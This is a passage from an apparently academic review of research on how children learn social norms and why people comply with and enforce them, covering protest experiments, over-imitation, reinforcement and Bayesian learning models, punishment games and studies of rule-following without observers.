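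| How the woman acted | Trials with protest, out of four: objects from her own bag | Trials with protest, out of four: junk from a rubbish bag |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose, for the child | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| On purpose, ignoring the child | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| By accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The accidental condition is the most informative because the woman made the same movement with the same result, so the puppet's method should have been about equally unfamiliar to all the children. Yet they objected mainly when she had acted deliberately. They might have paid closer attention to a deliberate action, but familiarity alone doesn't explain the difference. They also don't seem to have been obeying a teacher, since they protested at similar rates when the woman had ignored them.

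Schmidt and colleagues go beyond their results when they conclude that three-year-olds are "promiscuous normativists", who see norms where none exist. When the objects were junk, even children who saw a deliberate action objected in fewer than one trial in four. The researchers also counted mild responses as protest, including "You can slide it like this!" and showing the puppet the woman's method without saying anything about right or wrong. Some children probably did infer a rule, but others may only have thought that the woman's way was the interesting one and wanted to share it.

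Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, asked 104 children aged about three and a half to help set up a tea party. Each child picked her favourite items and then heard someone recommend different ones, either as what people conventionally use or as what the speaker liked. Children gave up their own choice more often for a convention than for a preference, whether the speaker was an adult or another child, so they were probably not just deferring to adult authority.

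*Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* (Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker, 2014) compared how children are influenced by what a group does and by what it approves of. In the main part of the experiment, 33 children aged about three watched films in which four adults got a toy out of a box one way and a fifth did it another way. The four reacted to the fifth with approval, disapproval or indifference, depending on the condition. Whatever the reaction, the children mostly copied the majority, although its method took more than three times as long as the fifth adult's.

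This is only weak evidence that three-year-olds care more about what is common than about what people approve of. A group can applaud someone for doing a thing differently without requiring everyone to do it that way, and a child who kept to the usual method broke no rule in any condition. The study also had only 11 children per condition, too few to detect a modest effect of approval.

### "Must" rules and pointless actions

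The psychologist Denise Cummins (1996) tested whether three- and four-year-olds reason differently about rules and statements of fact. She told them about toy mice, some of which squeaked. In one version, squeaky mice had to stay in the house, where a cat couldn't get them. In the other, someone claimed that all the squeaky mice were in the house. Cummins then asked the children which mice to check. In both versions, the useful ones to check are the mice outside, and children chose them more often when the statement was a rule. This difference need not mean that children have a special way of reasoning about rules, because the word "must" also makes the task easier by prompting them to look for a mouse that is somewhere it shouldn't be.

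Children also copy actions that obviously serve no purpose, a tendency psychologists call over-imitation. Turner and colleagues describe the classic demonstration by Horner and Whiten, in which children and chimpanzees watched someone use some unnecessary steps to get a reward out of a box. When the box was transparent, making it clear which steps were useless, the chimpanzees skipped those steps but the children still copied them.

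Ben Kenward (2012) concluded that the children he studied took the useless step to be part of how one ought to open the box, though they might not have known why. The 48 three- and five-year-olds watched a puppet skip the step, and most of them protested, even after the puppet had got the reward. This is evidence against the explanation that children misunderstand how the box works and think the useless steps help, because a child who thought the step was needed only to open the box should have lost interest once it was open.

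If children copy such steps because they think a norm requires them, they should stop when a more important norm conflicts with it. Keupp and colleagues (2016) tested this with a useless step that, in some conditions, destroyed something valuable belonging to the experimenter. Preschoolers copied the step less when it did damage. They were more likely to criticise a puppet for leaving the step out when it was harmless, and for doing it when it was destructive. This is hard to reconcile with automatic copying and fits the norm explanation well, but a child who copied to get on well with the experimenter would also have good reason not to break her things.

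The field study *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports that children and adults copied useless actions even when they didn't know they were in an experiment and had no interaction with the person they copied. A wish to please that person is an unlikely explanation, but the study doesn't particularly support an explanation based on norms either. According to its discussion, people may copy everything at first and drop the useless parts once they have some experience of their own. In *‘Over-imitation’*, a review that tabulates 54 studies, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues conclude that how much people over-imitate depends on the task, the action and the setting. They think reasoning about causes, wanting to affiliate with others and learning norms may all contribute. Over-imitation on its own is therefore weak evidence that a child has learned a norm. The protests in Kenward's study are better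 evidence, because the children gained nothing by correcting the puppet.

### Middle childhood

Children can correct a puppet without giving anything up. They take longer to start following norms of generosity, which require some sacrifice. Researchers often measure generosity with a dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a reward to give to another, who has no say.

Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025), in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, describe an experiment by Bailey House and colleagues with children aged four to fifteen in six societies. Before choosing between a generous and a selfish option, the children watched a video in which a local adult said either that the generous choice was right and the selfish one wrong, or that both were fine. Older children in all six societies were more generous after hearing the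 generous choice called right. The effect appeared between ages six and eight and then grew, and by ten the children's choices were similar to those of local adults.

If the children had just been obeying an adult, we might expect the youngest to have responded at least as strongly as the others. But the youngest may have understood the message and been unable to resist keeping the reward. An experiment in *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* shows that children of about this age can tell the difference between what they want and what they should do. German six- to nine-year-olds were more likely to share when the experimenter told them to share as they thought they ought to than when told to share as they wished.

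In such experiments, the norm is put into words. Schroeder and colleagues tested whether children could work out norms for themselves in an unfamiliar place. They gave 99 children aged nine to eleven from the Boston area a slideshow tour of "Neighborhood X". Half saw people behaving well, such as cleaning off graffiti, and half saw matching scenes of people behaving badly, such as spraying graffiti. The children then estimated how many people in the neighborhood would do each of five things, such as recycling or littering. Three of the five hadn't appeared in the slides. Finally, the children played a dictator game with a child from Neighborhood X.

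The two groups formed very different views of the neighbourhood, even about behaviour they hadn't seen. The better a child thought people behaved there, the more she gave, although the slides had shown nobody giving anything away. The effect did not extend to a later task in which children could help the experimenters. Children's views of their own neighbourhoods best predicted how much they helped. A passing good or bad mood would probably have affected both tasks, so it is an unlikely explanation for the difference in giving. The children also did the study online at home, and their parents were told to leave them alone, so they had less reason than usual to perform for an adult.

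It is less clear that the children were following a norm in the strict sense. The questions that predicted giving were about what people in Neighborhood X do, not what they expect of one another. A child might give less to someone from a rough neighbourhood because she likes him less. *The emergence of human prosociality* (Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt, 2014) makes a similar point, that sharing in general can come from concern for the other person or simply from what a child has been taught. The sample was also narrow, since most of the children lived in homes their parents owned and nearly all had parents of European ancestry.

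McAuliffe and colleagues told American four- to nine-year-olds either how many sweets they should give or how many most children gave. Children gave more when they heard a higher number, and it made no difference which kind of norm they had heard about. This could mean that children start out with a single idea covering both what is usual and what is right. It could equally mean that they understand the difference but treat what most children do as a sign of what they should do.

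Enforcement also appears in many cultures by this age. Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues (2022) taught a sorting game to children aged five to eight in eight societies, then let each child watch another child play by a different rule. In every society, children intervened more often when the other child seemed to be breaking the rule than when he was following it. How often they intervened and whether they used words or gestures varied between societies.

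### What an early start establishes

The experiments with three-year-olds weaken the idea that children understand norms only after years of school or sophisticated moral discussion. They also count somewhat against Heyes's account of early enforcement, in which small children object to what is unfamiliar. Max's building was just as familiar when he had said he would dax, and the accidental demonstration with the snail shell looked much like the deliberate one. By three at the latest, children consider what a person means to do and which activity he says he has joined. Heyes could reply that children learn this from being corrected, and that such learning needs no mechanism specialised for norms.

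Children's early grasp of norms is weak evidence that the ability is innate, because they have already had many chances to learn. By eleven months, an infant has seen thousands of smiles and frowns, and Köster and Hepach note that approval and disapproval are already part of infants' lives. A three-year-old has heard "not like that" many times. When she treats a stranger's odd way of pushing a snail shell as the proper way, she may have learned from experience that adults who deliberately do something strange with an object usually have a reason. The protest experiments varied what children saw in one session, not how much correction they had received at home, so they aren't the poverty-wealth test that Heyes wants. Most were also done with children in German cities, so they don't establish whether three-year-olds elsewhere would protest at the same age.

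The cross-cultural results come closer to such a test, because the children grew up very differently. House and colleagues found that children began responding to a stated norm at about the same age in all six societies, as one would expect if an inherited norm system develops on its own timetable. But self-control and the ability to understand other people also improve during childhood, and either could produce the same pattern without being specialised for norms.

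Abilities also appear at different ages. Three-year-olds correct other people's mistakes in a game, but children's giving begins to follow a stated norm only at about six to eight. This gap seems to conflict with Sripada and Stich's expectation that the motives to comply and to punish arrive together, but the comparison is unfair because the younger children were enforcing rules that required no sacrifice from them, while the older ones were giving up rewards. A better test would use one norm that requires a sacrifice and record when the same children first object to other people's violations and when they first comply with it themselves.

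## Whether general-purpose learning is enough to acquire norms

By the age of three, children have had plenty of time to learn about norms, but it is less clear what kind of learning could make this possible. The two main candidates are reinforcement learning and Bayesian learning. In reinforcement learning, a person or animal repeats actions that turned out well and drops those that turned out badly. In Bayesian learning, a person considers several explanations of what she has seen and favours those that make it most probable. People use both to learn about things that have nothing to do with norms, such as which berries are sweet or what a word means. If people can also learn norms in these ways, there is less reason to believe in the special acquisition mechanism that Sripada and Stich propose.

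### Learning from smiles and frowns

Many models of reinforcement learning use one simple rule for updating an expectation:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is how good the learner expects an action to be, and r is how good it turns out to be. The prediction error is r − V. The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how far the latest result shifts the expectation.

Suppose a girl has no expectations about sharing her toys, so V, the value she expects from sharing, starts at 0. A smile from her mother counts as 1 and a frown as −1, and the learning rate α is 0.3. She shares a toy, her mother smiles, and V rises to 0.3. A second smile raises it to 0.51 and a third to about 0.66. Each smile has less effect than the last because she increasingly expects it. The frowns she gets for refusing to share push the value of refusing below zero. The next time another child asks for a toy,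 she will probably hand it over.

The child now complies with a norm of sharing, perhaps even when her mother is out of the room. But the same equation describes how she learns not to touch a hot stove, so it doesn't explain how she comes to see some actions as wrong and others as merely unpleasant. It also covers only her own actions, so it doesn't predict that she will object when her brother refuses to share with somebody else. Yet three-year-olds readily correct a puppet whose mistakes don't affect them.

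The girl also needs to know which situations are alike. Suppose she gives her lunch to the dog and her mother frowns. If she treats this as another case of sharing, the value of sharing falls from 0.66 to about 0.16, and she becomes less willing to share her toys. Adults face the same problem. Matteo Colombo's *Two Neurocomputational Building Blocks of Social Norm Compliance* gives the example of tipping, which North Americans do in restaurants and taxis but not in shoe shops. Especially good service may prompt a generous tip in North America, but generally not in Japan. Colombo suggests that people use Bayesian inference to work out what kind of situation they are in and reinforcement learning to find out which actions are rewarding in it, and neither process is specific to social life.

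### Reward circuits and dopamine

If people learn norms by reinforcement, disagreeing with a group should affect the brain somewhat like a disappointing reward. Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning Signal Predicts Social Conformity*, scanned people while they rated the attractiveness of faces and then saw how a group had supposedly rated them. According to the review *The neuroscience of social conformity*, disagreement increased activity in the rostral cingulate zone, which deals with conflict, and reduced it in the nucleus accumbens, which is associated with expecting a reward. The stronger this response, the more likely people were to move towards the group's opinion when they rated the face again.

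Later work makes it less clear that people conform because agreement is rewarding. *The Conforming Brain and Deontological Resolve* (Pincus, LaViers and colleagues, 2014) found no significant relationship between how strongly people's reward areas responded to social feedback and how much they conformed. The review *Social learning across adolescence* describes a study in which conformity and non-social prediction errors activated the same regions, but in distinguishable patterns.

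Mauter and Liljeholm (2026), in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, used a behavioural experiment to test whether agreeing with others feels good. They had 359 people play an online gambling game in groups of three. Each player chose one of two shapes, then saw what the others had chosen and what each shape paid. The background colour of the results screen depended on whether the player had won and whether the others had agreed with her. Players were more likely to stick with a losing shape if both of the others had also chosen it. If agreement had felt good, players should also have come to like the colours that went with it. They did come to like the colours that went with winning money, at least when playing for themselves rather than for charity, but they showed no such liking for the colours that went with agreement.

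A model in which players copied one another fitted their choices better than one in which agreement was a reward. Copying, like learning from reward, is a general-purpose process, so this result doesn't support the idea of a norm module. It also doesn't show that smiles and frowns are ineffective, because the players never met and nobody reacted to anyone's choice.

Other evidence comes from a drug experiment in *Dopaminergic challenge dissociates learning from primary versus secondary sources of information* (Rybicki, Sowden and colleagues, 2022). People repeatedly chose between two options to win points, and could learn from their own results and from a marker showing what an earlier group had chosen. The task was set up so that the main source of information was their own results for some participants and the group's choices for others. *The devil is in the task structure* (Nafcha and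 Hertz, 2022) gives a similar example of choosing a novel, where a reader can rely on a critic's recommendation or on her own liking for historical fiction.

Participants took haloperidol, which blocks a type of dopamine receptor, on one day and a placebo on another. Haloperidol reduced the learning rate for the main source from 0.45 to 0.39 on a transformed scale, but had no significant effect on the other source. The drug's effect did not detectably depend on whether the main source was social. The data favoured models without such a difference by about 7.5 to 1, which is moderate evidence, and the main analysis included only 31 people.

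So learning from other people and learning from one's own results probably depend on dopamine in similar ways, but they could still be separate mechanisms. A bigger problem is that neither this study nor the one on faces involved a rule. Nobody is obliged to find a face attractive or to follow an earlier group's tip. Heyes expects nativists to object that such experiments are about descriptive norms. Her main answer is that people don't keep descriptive and prescriptive norms apart.

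### Working out a rule from examples

The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues have studied prescriptive rules directly. Their theory relies on the size principle, by which each further example that fits two hypotheses favours the one that covers fewer possibilities.

The girl in the fishing village hears an old man shout at three people, each of whom has just stepped over a net. She considers a narrow rule, which forbids stepping over any of the village's four kinds of net, and a broad rule, which forbids stepping over any of its twelve kinds of fishing gear, including the nets. If people break whichever rule is in force at random, so that each kind of violation is equally common, a violation has a 1 in 4 chance of involving any particular kind of net under the narrow rule, but only a 1 in 12 chance under the broad rule. Each shout is therefore three times as probable under the narrow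 rule, and three shouts favour that rule by (12/4)³, or 27 to 1. If the rule were broad, it would be a suspicious coincidence that none of the three shouts was about other gear, such as a lobster pot or an anchor.

Her prior beliefs also matter. If she had thought the broad rule nine times as likely as the narrow one, the three shouts would leave the narrow rule ahead by only 3 to 1. A single shout about a lobster pot would then eliminate the narrow rule. And if nets were the only gear anyone left lying about, she would hear shouts about nets under either rule and could not learn from them which was in force.

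The size principle also helps to explain how children learn words. A child who hears people use "dog" for several different dogs, but never for a cat, can infer that the word doesn't mean "animal", even if nobody tells her that cats aren't dogs. The principle is therefore a good candidate for a general-purpose way of learning norms.

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) applies the size principle to the distinction between causing an outcome and allowing it, which some theorists attribute to an innate moral grammar. A rule against dropping litter usually doesn't require people to pick up litter that others have dropped. Such a rule is called act-based because it forbids causing an outcome but not allowing it. An outcome-based rule would forbid both. If all the violations a child sees involve somebody causing the outcome, the size principle favours the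 act-based rule because it is narrower.

Judgment Misguided's blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which people learned new rules from examples of violations. When every example involved someone whose action had caused an outcome, people extended the rule to new actions with new outcomes, but not to failures to prevent an outcome.

But people also inferred an act-based rule after seeing only one intentional violation, and a single example usually gives the narrower rule only a modest advantage. This could mean that people have an innate bias towards act-based rules. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) suggests that they learn it. Most of the rules people meet are act-based, so they come to expect that the next one will be too. Similarly, someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found only one colour in each might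 guess the colour of all the marbles in a new bag after seeing one. The paper reports three studies that support this explanation. They show that the bias could be learned, but adults have already met thousands of rules, so finding the bias in adults can't show whether they were born with it.

### Whom a rule applies to

Some rules apply only to certain people. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested whether people use the size principle to work out whom a rule applies to. They told 480 adults about an island with rules. In most versions, the island had two groups, Hibbles and Glerks, and about a third of each group shared a feature, such as wearing a ribbon. Participants then saw four members of one group who had that feature, each labelled as breaking the rule, and judged whether others were breaking it too.

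If the rule applied to everyone, it would be a striking coincidence for all four rule-breakers to come from a small minority, but not for them all to come from a large majority. The adults' answers changed in the expected direction.

| Share of the island's inhabitants in the rule-breakers' group | Odds for the narrow rule from the size principle alone | Usable trials in which adults applied the rule only to that group |
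|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 54% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 45% |
| 80% | About 2.4 to 1 | 43% |

The differences can't come entirely from an automatic assumption that each group has its own rules, because the groups had the same names and wore ribbons at the same rate throughout. But the differences are small compared with those in the odds, which are calculated on the assumption that the four examples are a random sample of rule-breakers. Adults seem to have had a strong prior belief that rules apply to everyone, or to have doubted that the examples were random. Partington and colleagues also found that people favoured inclusive rules more than an unbiased Bayesian learner would.

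In a second experiment with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds took the size of the group into account, while five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone whatever the group's size. In an earlier study that Partington and colleagues describe, three- and four-year-olds made a similar statistical inference about preferences. When someone took blue flowers from a box that contained mostly red circles, the children concluded that she liked blue flowers. Children may therefore be able to reason statistically well before they apply that reasoning to the scope of rules, although the task with the islanders was also more complicated.

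### Actions that no rule mentions

No parent can list everything a child may and may not do, so children need some way to judge actions that nobody has mentioned. They could assume that these actions are allowed or that they are forbidden. Nichols and Gaus (2018, *Unspoken Rules*) studied how people choose between these assumptions, and Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023, *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*) repeated the study and extended it to children.

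In one experiment, 80 adults heard about a farm with four barns and a book containing only two rules for the mice who lived there. Half the adults were given rules that allowed mice to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and the other half were given rules that forbade both. The adults then rated how permissible it was for a mouse to visit the green barn, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 1.93 when the book listed permissions and 5.74 when it listed prohibitions.

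This makes sense if people assume that whoever wrote the rules knew them all and was trying to be helpful. Someone who bothers to say that two barns are allowed probably means that the others aren't. People make the same inference when a waiter says that the set lunch comes with soup or salad, so the inference doesn't require a special way of thinking about norms.

The 103 children, aged four to six, answered similarly but less consistently. When two barns were forbidden, 25 of 35 said Marky could enter the green one, and older children were more likely than younger ones to say so. When two barns were allowed, 23 of 34 said he couldn't enter the green one, a result just short of statistical significance.

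Children and adults differed more when the rules were that mice *had to* visit the red and yellow barns. Adults tended to think Marky could visit the green barn once he had done his duty, while 23 out of 33 children said he wasn't allowed to. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children may be especially strict about norms, or may confuse what people must do with what they can do. They also wonder whether American adults answer as they do because their culture values individual choice. A general account of how people reason about helpful teachers doesn't obviously predict this difference, so explaining it also requires facts about development or culture.

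### From "common" to "right"

Learning from frequencies could also explain why people often mistake what a group usually does for what its members should do. Steven Roberts and his colleagues told children that Hibbles eat one kind of berry and Glerks eat another. Most children between three and twelve said it was "not okay" for a Glerk to eat the Hibbles' berries, and the younger ones were especially likely to say so. In a similar study, children aged four to thirteen disapproved of someone who listened to different music from the rest of the group. Some explained that it was "not allowed", although nobody had mentioned a rule.

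Adults also connect what is common with what is acceptable. Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues asked people in 30 European countries about questionable behaviour, such as paying cash to avoid tax. The more common people thought the behaviour was, the more justifiable they tended to find it. In an experiment by Bear and Knobe, people similarly combined what was usual with what was ideal when judging what was normal.

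Heyes bases her objection to a mechanism reserved for prescriptive norms on this evidence. If people had such a mechanism, she argues, information about what is common might still sway very young children, or adults answering in a hurry, but it shouldn't keep affecting considered judgements throughout life. A nativist could reply that people also have a built-in tendency to copy the majority. But researchers think that tendency affects all kinds of social learning, so Heyes regards this reply as a retreat from the claim that norms have their own machinery.

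The evidence is less damaging than it first appears. Parents often state rules as descriptions, as in "We don't eat with our fingers", so a child who hears that "Hibbles eat red berries" may reasonably suspect a rule, as Partington and colleagues also point out. Eriksson's result is a correlation, which could arise because people do more of what they already consider justifiable. A stagnar of the wrong length is a poor tool rather than a violation of a social norm.

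Emily Foster-Hanson and colleagues found that children and adults disapprove of animals that behave unusually for their species. A specialised mechanism for learning social norms does not easily explain this, because few people think that animals agree on how to behave. The finding suggests that a general preference for what is typical affects judgements about norms, even if a specialised mechanism also contributes to them.

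### What the learners already have

Nativists can reply that the Bayesian experiments don't explain where learners get the concepts they use to represent rules. In *Rational rules* (2021), Nichols uses general-purpose learning to explain why people expect rules to be act-based and why they assume they are free to do whatever no rule forbids. But, as Heyes observes, his learners already have the concepts of agent, intention and cause. Without these concepts, they couldn't consider a rule that forbids intentionally causing harm but doesn't forbid allowing it.

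This part of the reply does little to support a norm module, because people need the same concepts to understand why someone is running for a bus or how a window got broken. The concepts might be innate without being specialised for norms.

The concept of a rule is a more serious difficulty. Partington and colleagues told people that the island had rules, and said "This is against the rule" as they pointed out each violation. Stegall and colleagues told them that the mice were supposed to follow the rules in a book. Participants in both studies only had to work out what the rules covered. The girl in the fishing village must also realise that the old man is enforcing a rule, rather than just being bad-tempered or worried about his nets. The size principle can help her choose between possible rules only if she is already considering rules.

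Partington and colleagues cite research finding that young children rarely hear moral rules explained at home and mostly hear "no!" or "don't!" Such commands, together with frowns, could teach a child what her mother dislikes, but no one has yet shown how general-purpose learning would lead her from that to the idea that it is forbidden to everyone, including her mother. Timing is another difficulty, because three-year-olds already correct other people's mistakes, while the inferences that Nichols and his colleagues have found in children appear between about four and eight. Simpler tasks might reveal these inferences at younger ages.

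Heyes thinks that children build the concept of a rule gradually through conversation. Researchers can't test this by raising a child without conversation, but they can build an artificial learner that starts without the concept and see whether it develops one from rewards, disapproval and examples alone.

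## Why people follow norms when nobody is watching

*Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, by the philosopher Daniel Kelly, describes a scholar who spends a lifetime studying the norms of ancient Sparta without feeling bound by any of them. People usually do feel bound by the norms of their own group. Sripada and Stich claim that people have a substantial motive to comply beyond any hope of reward, concern for reputation or fear of punishment.

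Kelly contrasts this with a driver who keeps to the speed limit only to avoid a fine, and who speeds up when she knows there are no police on the road. Researchers can therefore look for an intrinsic motive by removing the other reasons for complying and seeing how much compliance remains.

Sripada and Stich borrow several rough, everyday tests of this kind from the economist Robert Frank. People tip at a highway restaurant they will never revisit, take their litter home from a lonely beach and return lost wallets full of cash. But a waiter can see who leaves a tip, and someone who returns a wallet may just feel sorry for its owner. The beach is a better example, though even there a visitor may worry that somebody will come along. The book chapter *What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?* points out that people often comply for several reasons at once, which makes it hard to identify the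 main one.

Experimenters can more thoroughly remove the other reasons for following a norm. They have to rule out kindness as well as selfishness as motives, and convince participants that nobody will reward, punish or recognise them.

### Cooperation between strangers

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Strangers who play once and anonymously cannot gain anything later by cooperating now. Sripada and Stich report that people routinely cooperate anyway, even when experimenters have told them they will play only once and remain anonymous.

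Sripada and Stich conclude that these players are following norms of fairness and reciprocity as ends in themselves. But a player might cooperate because she wants the other person to do well. The psychologist Daniel Batson found in many experiments that people often help others for the others' sake, especially when they feel empathy. Someone can want to help a stranger without thinking she has to. Cooperation in these games is therefore good evidence that people aren't purely selfish, but it doesn't show that they are following a norm.

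Sripada and Stich's main example is an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002), in which 240 people played in groups of four. Each player received 20 units of money to keep or invest in a group project. Every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, including the investor, so the investor lost 0.6 units although the group as a whole gained 0.6.

If all four invested everything, the project received 80 units and each player ended up with 80 × 0.4 = 32. If nobody invested, each kept 20. If three invested everything and the fourth nothing, each player received 60 × 0.4 = 24 from the project, and the free rider also kept her 20, finishing with 44.

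In one condition, players then learned what the others had invested and could pay to punish them. Each unit spent on punishment took three units from the person punished. A contributor with 24 units who spent two on punishing the free rider would finish with 22 and reduce the free rider's total from 44 to 38. The groups changed after each of the six rounds and nobody knew who the other members were, so a punisher couldn't build a reputation or benefit if the free rider became more generous later. Yet 84.3% of players punished somebody at least once, and 34.3% did so five times or more.

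Players who couldn't punish also invested much more than purely selfish people would have. But their cooperation broke down, whereas cooperation flourished when players could punish. If the players had an intrinsic motive to contribute, it wasn't strong enough to keep cooperation going without enforcement.

### Paying to punish

The social theorist Jon Elster (2005) calls this kind of punishment altruistic "at least in its consequences", because the punisher gives something up and whoever plays with the offender next benefits. But a contributor who lost money because of the free rider may simply want revenge.

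In *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) found that cooperators punished almost only defectors, while defectors also spent a considerable amount on punishing cooperators. In some games, each unit of punishment cost the punisher and the target the same amount, so punishing couldn't change the difference between their earnings. Defectors stopped punishing cooperators in these games, so they had apparently been trying to get further ahead. Cooperators spent even more on punishment, so they can't just have been trying to catch up. Their behaviour fits both a motive to enforce a norm and anger at having been cheated.

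Bystanders have no loss to avenge, so when they punish, it is better evidence of a motive to enforce norms than when victims do. Heyes cites experiments in which people paid to punish unfair players in games where they had no stake. In other experiments, people paid to punish even when they believed the offender would never find out, so they couldn't have been trying to teach the offender a lesson. Sripada and Stich describe a study in which Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues showed people films of somebody doing wrong and offered them several endings. People preferred the wrongdoer to suffer, to know why and to be humiliated in public. They rejected an ending in which he felt genuine remorse and became a better person. However, the viewers gave up nothing to choose an ending, and people may want things from a story that they wouldn't want in life.

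Heyes accepts that people are intrinsically motivated to punish, but she thinks laboratory games exaggerate the strength of this motive. In a laboratory, the experimenter is always watching, and participants may want to impress her. In more naturalistic studies of Western populations, bystanders rarely make a sacrifice to punish strangers when nobody is watching. Ethnographers report that people in small-scale societies rarely do so either, unless the offender has seriously harmed them or their relatives.

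Some researchers have designed games in which they could see only the overall distribution of choices, not what any particular person chose. This weakens the objection that participants follow norms because they are being watched, but participants still know that somebody is studying how people behave. They may also bring habits from ordinary life, where they usually meet the same people again.

Outside the laboratory, bystanders have good reasons not to punish someone who breaks a norm. A stranger who jumps a queue, for example, may turn violent if criticized. Sripada and Stich allow for this by saying that the motive to punish makes punishment more likely but doesn't always lead to it. That is reasonable, but it means evidence that people rarely punish can't refute their claim unless researchers also measure how much people want to punish.

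Heyes also argues that a wish to punish need not be specific to humans or to norms. Dominant chimpanzees punish others who steal their food, and laboratory rats, mice and hamsters will work for a chance to fight. In another experiment she cites, people shown a video that made them angry punished more than people shown one that made them happy, although the videos had nothing to do with the game.

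All this concerns enforcement. People who leave strangers unpunished may still follow norms themselves when they are alone.

### A rule that helps nobody

The best test of compliance would use a rule that benefits nobody, so that kindness can't explain why people follow it. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports a series of such experiments with 14,034 participants, most of them recruited online in the United States. Participants moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. They began with 20 units of money, worth a dollar in total, and lost one unit every second. The experimenters told them that they would earn the most by moving as fast as possible, and that the rule was to wait at the light until it turned green. The wait took 12 seconds. There was no penalty for breaking the rule, nobody else gained or lost by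 it, and the experimenters couldn't identify the participants.

Of the 4,970 people who went straight to the task, 70% waited. Of another 2,762 who first had to answer questions about how much they would earn by following or breaking the rule, 57.8% waited. Some of the first group had probably not thought about how much money they would lose by waiting. On average, people who followed the rule gave up nearly half of what they could have earned.

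Habits learned on real roads don't explain much of this. In a version with no traffic light, the rule was to wait in a grey area until a cross disappeared, and 59.7% of participants obeyed it after answering the questions about earnings. A wish to impress the experimenter doesn't seem to explain much either. When 103 students did the traffic light task in a laboratory at Nottingham, where the experimenters knew who they were, 60.2% waited, about the same share as online. This comparison is only suggestive, because the laboratory sample was small and the students differed from the online participants in other ways.

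Even when alone, people may care what others would think. In a separate group of observers, 90% said most people would consider breaking the rule socially inappropriate. The researchers therefore asked further participants whether they would follow the rule in five scenarios. For some participants, the scenarios differed in how many people disapproved of breaking the rule, and for others, in how many people followed it.

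| Response across the five scenarios | When disapproval varied | When others' behaviour varied |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the rule | 19% | 20% |
| Follow it only once enough people disapprove of breaking it, or enough people follow it | 30% | 31% |
| Always break it | 29% | 34% |
| No steady pattern | 22% | 15% |

Combining these answers with those from a later experiment, Gächter and colleagues estimate that about 23% of people follow the rule unconditionally. They treat this as the minimum share of people who respect rules for their own sake. The estimate may be too high, because no participant saw both sets of scenarios. Someone who would follow the rule even if nobody disapproved of breaking it might break it if she learned that nobody else was following it.

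Participants also responded to what they saw others do. In a second round, 77% of those on their own followed the rule, compared with 55% of those who watched six other players all break it. Seeing a single rule-breaker in a group of two or more reduced compliance by about eight percentage points, while seeing everyone obey hardly raised it. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, also found that people broke rules more after seeing others do so.

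In the last set of experiments, the researchers added ordinary reasons for complying one at a time.

| Consequences of breaking the rule | Participants who followed it |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| The Red Cross loses a one-dollar donation | 61% |
| The donation is lost, and there is a 10% chance of losing all earnings from the task | 62% |
| The donation is lost, and there is a 90% chance of losing all earnings from the task | 78% |

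People with no ordinary reason to follow the rule complied more than two-thirds as often as people who could expect to lose everything by breaking it. But the stakes were small, and people who follow a pointless rule when it costs them 50 cents may not follow one that costs them a month's pay.

A bigger problem, which Gächter and colleagues acknowledge, is that people may have waited because an experimenter told them to. They reply that every rule demands something of people, and that obedience to such demands is what they wanted to study. This is a fair reply if the subject is rules in general, but a social norm belongs to a group, and someone who readily obeys a person in charge might not feel bound by her neighbours' unwritten customs.

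In *Perceived legitimacy of normative expectations motivates compliance with social norms*, Andrighetto, Grieco and Tummolini (2015) designed an experiment in which nobody could respond to a violation, even with disapproval. Participants could still be motivated to comply if they thought others were entitled to expect it of them.

Together, these experiments make it hard to argue that people comply only for reward, reputation or safety. They don't show what else motivates people, or whether that motive is specific to norms.

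### Four explanations of the motive

The norm system may have a motive of its own, which it attaches to every rule it acquires. This motive would be psychologically primitive, meaning that it isn't made up of other motives. Kelly sets out this view without endorsing it, and contrasts it with the view that the norm system borrows its motives from elsewhere. For instance, a tendency to imitate might make people follow norms, while anger might make them punish those who don't. On the second view, a mechanism for norms could be specialised even though its motives are all general-purpose, so intrinsic motivation alone is not evidence of a special norm motive.

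Kelly suggests two ways to argue for a primitive motive. The first is to look for it in other animals, as the philosopher Peter Carruthers did for curiosity. But most researchers think that only humans have a norm system, and a motive that evolved recently wouldn't appear in other species. The second is to rule out the alternatives, such as imitation, anger and ordinary desires, one by one. That would be slow, and the argument would fail if researchers had overlooked an alternative.

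On Heyes's account, compliance becomes rewarding through experience, as it did for the girl in the fishing village who came to enjoy walking round nets. It may also become a habit, which can keep people complying even if they don't enjoy it. Heyes suggests that Victorian children who stood up whenever an adult entered the room would eventually have found it hard to stop if somebody had told them to.

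It is harder for this account to explain why participants followed the rule about the grey area, since nobody had ever praised them for waiting in one. Heyes would have to say that they had learned to find following rules in general rewarding. That is plausible for adults, who have received approval for following many kinds of rules since childhood. Michael and Tummolini (2025), in *Intrinsically motivated norm compliance and the sense of obligation*, offer a related explanation that combines reinforcement learning with a theory of basic psychological needs. If complying satisfies a need, such as the need to belong, people could be motivated to follow a new norm before anyone has rewarded them for it.

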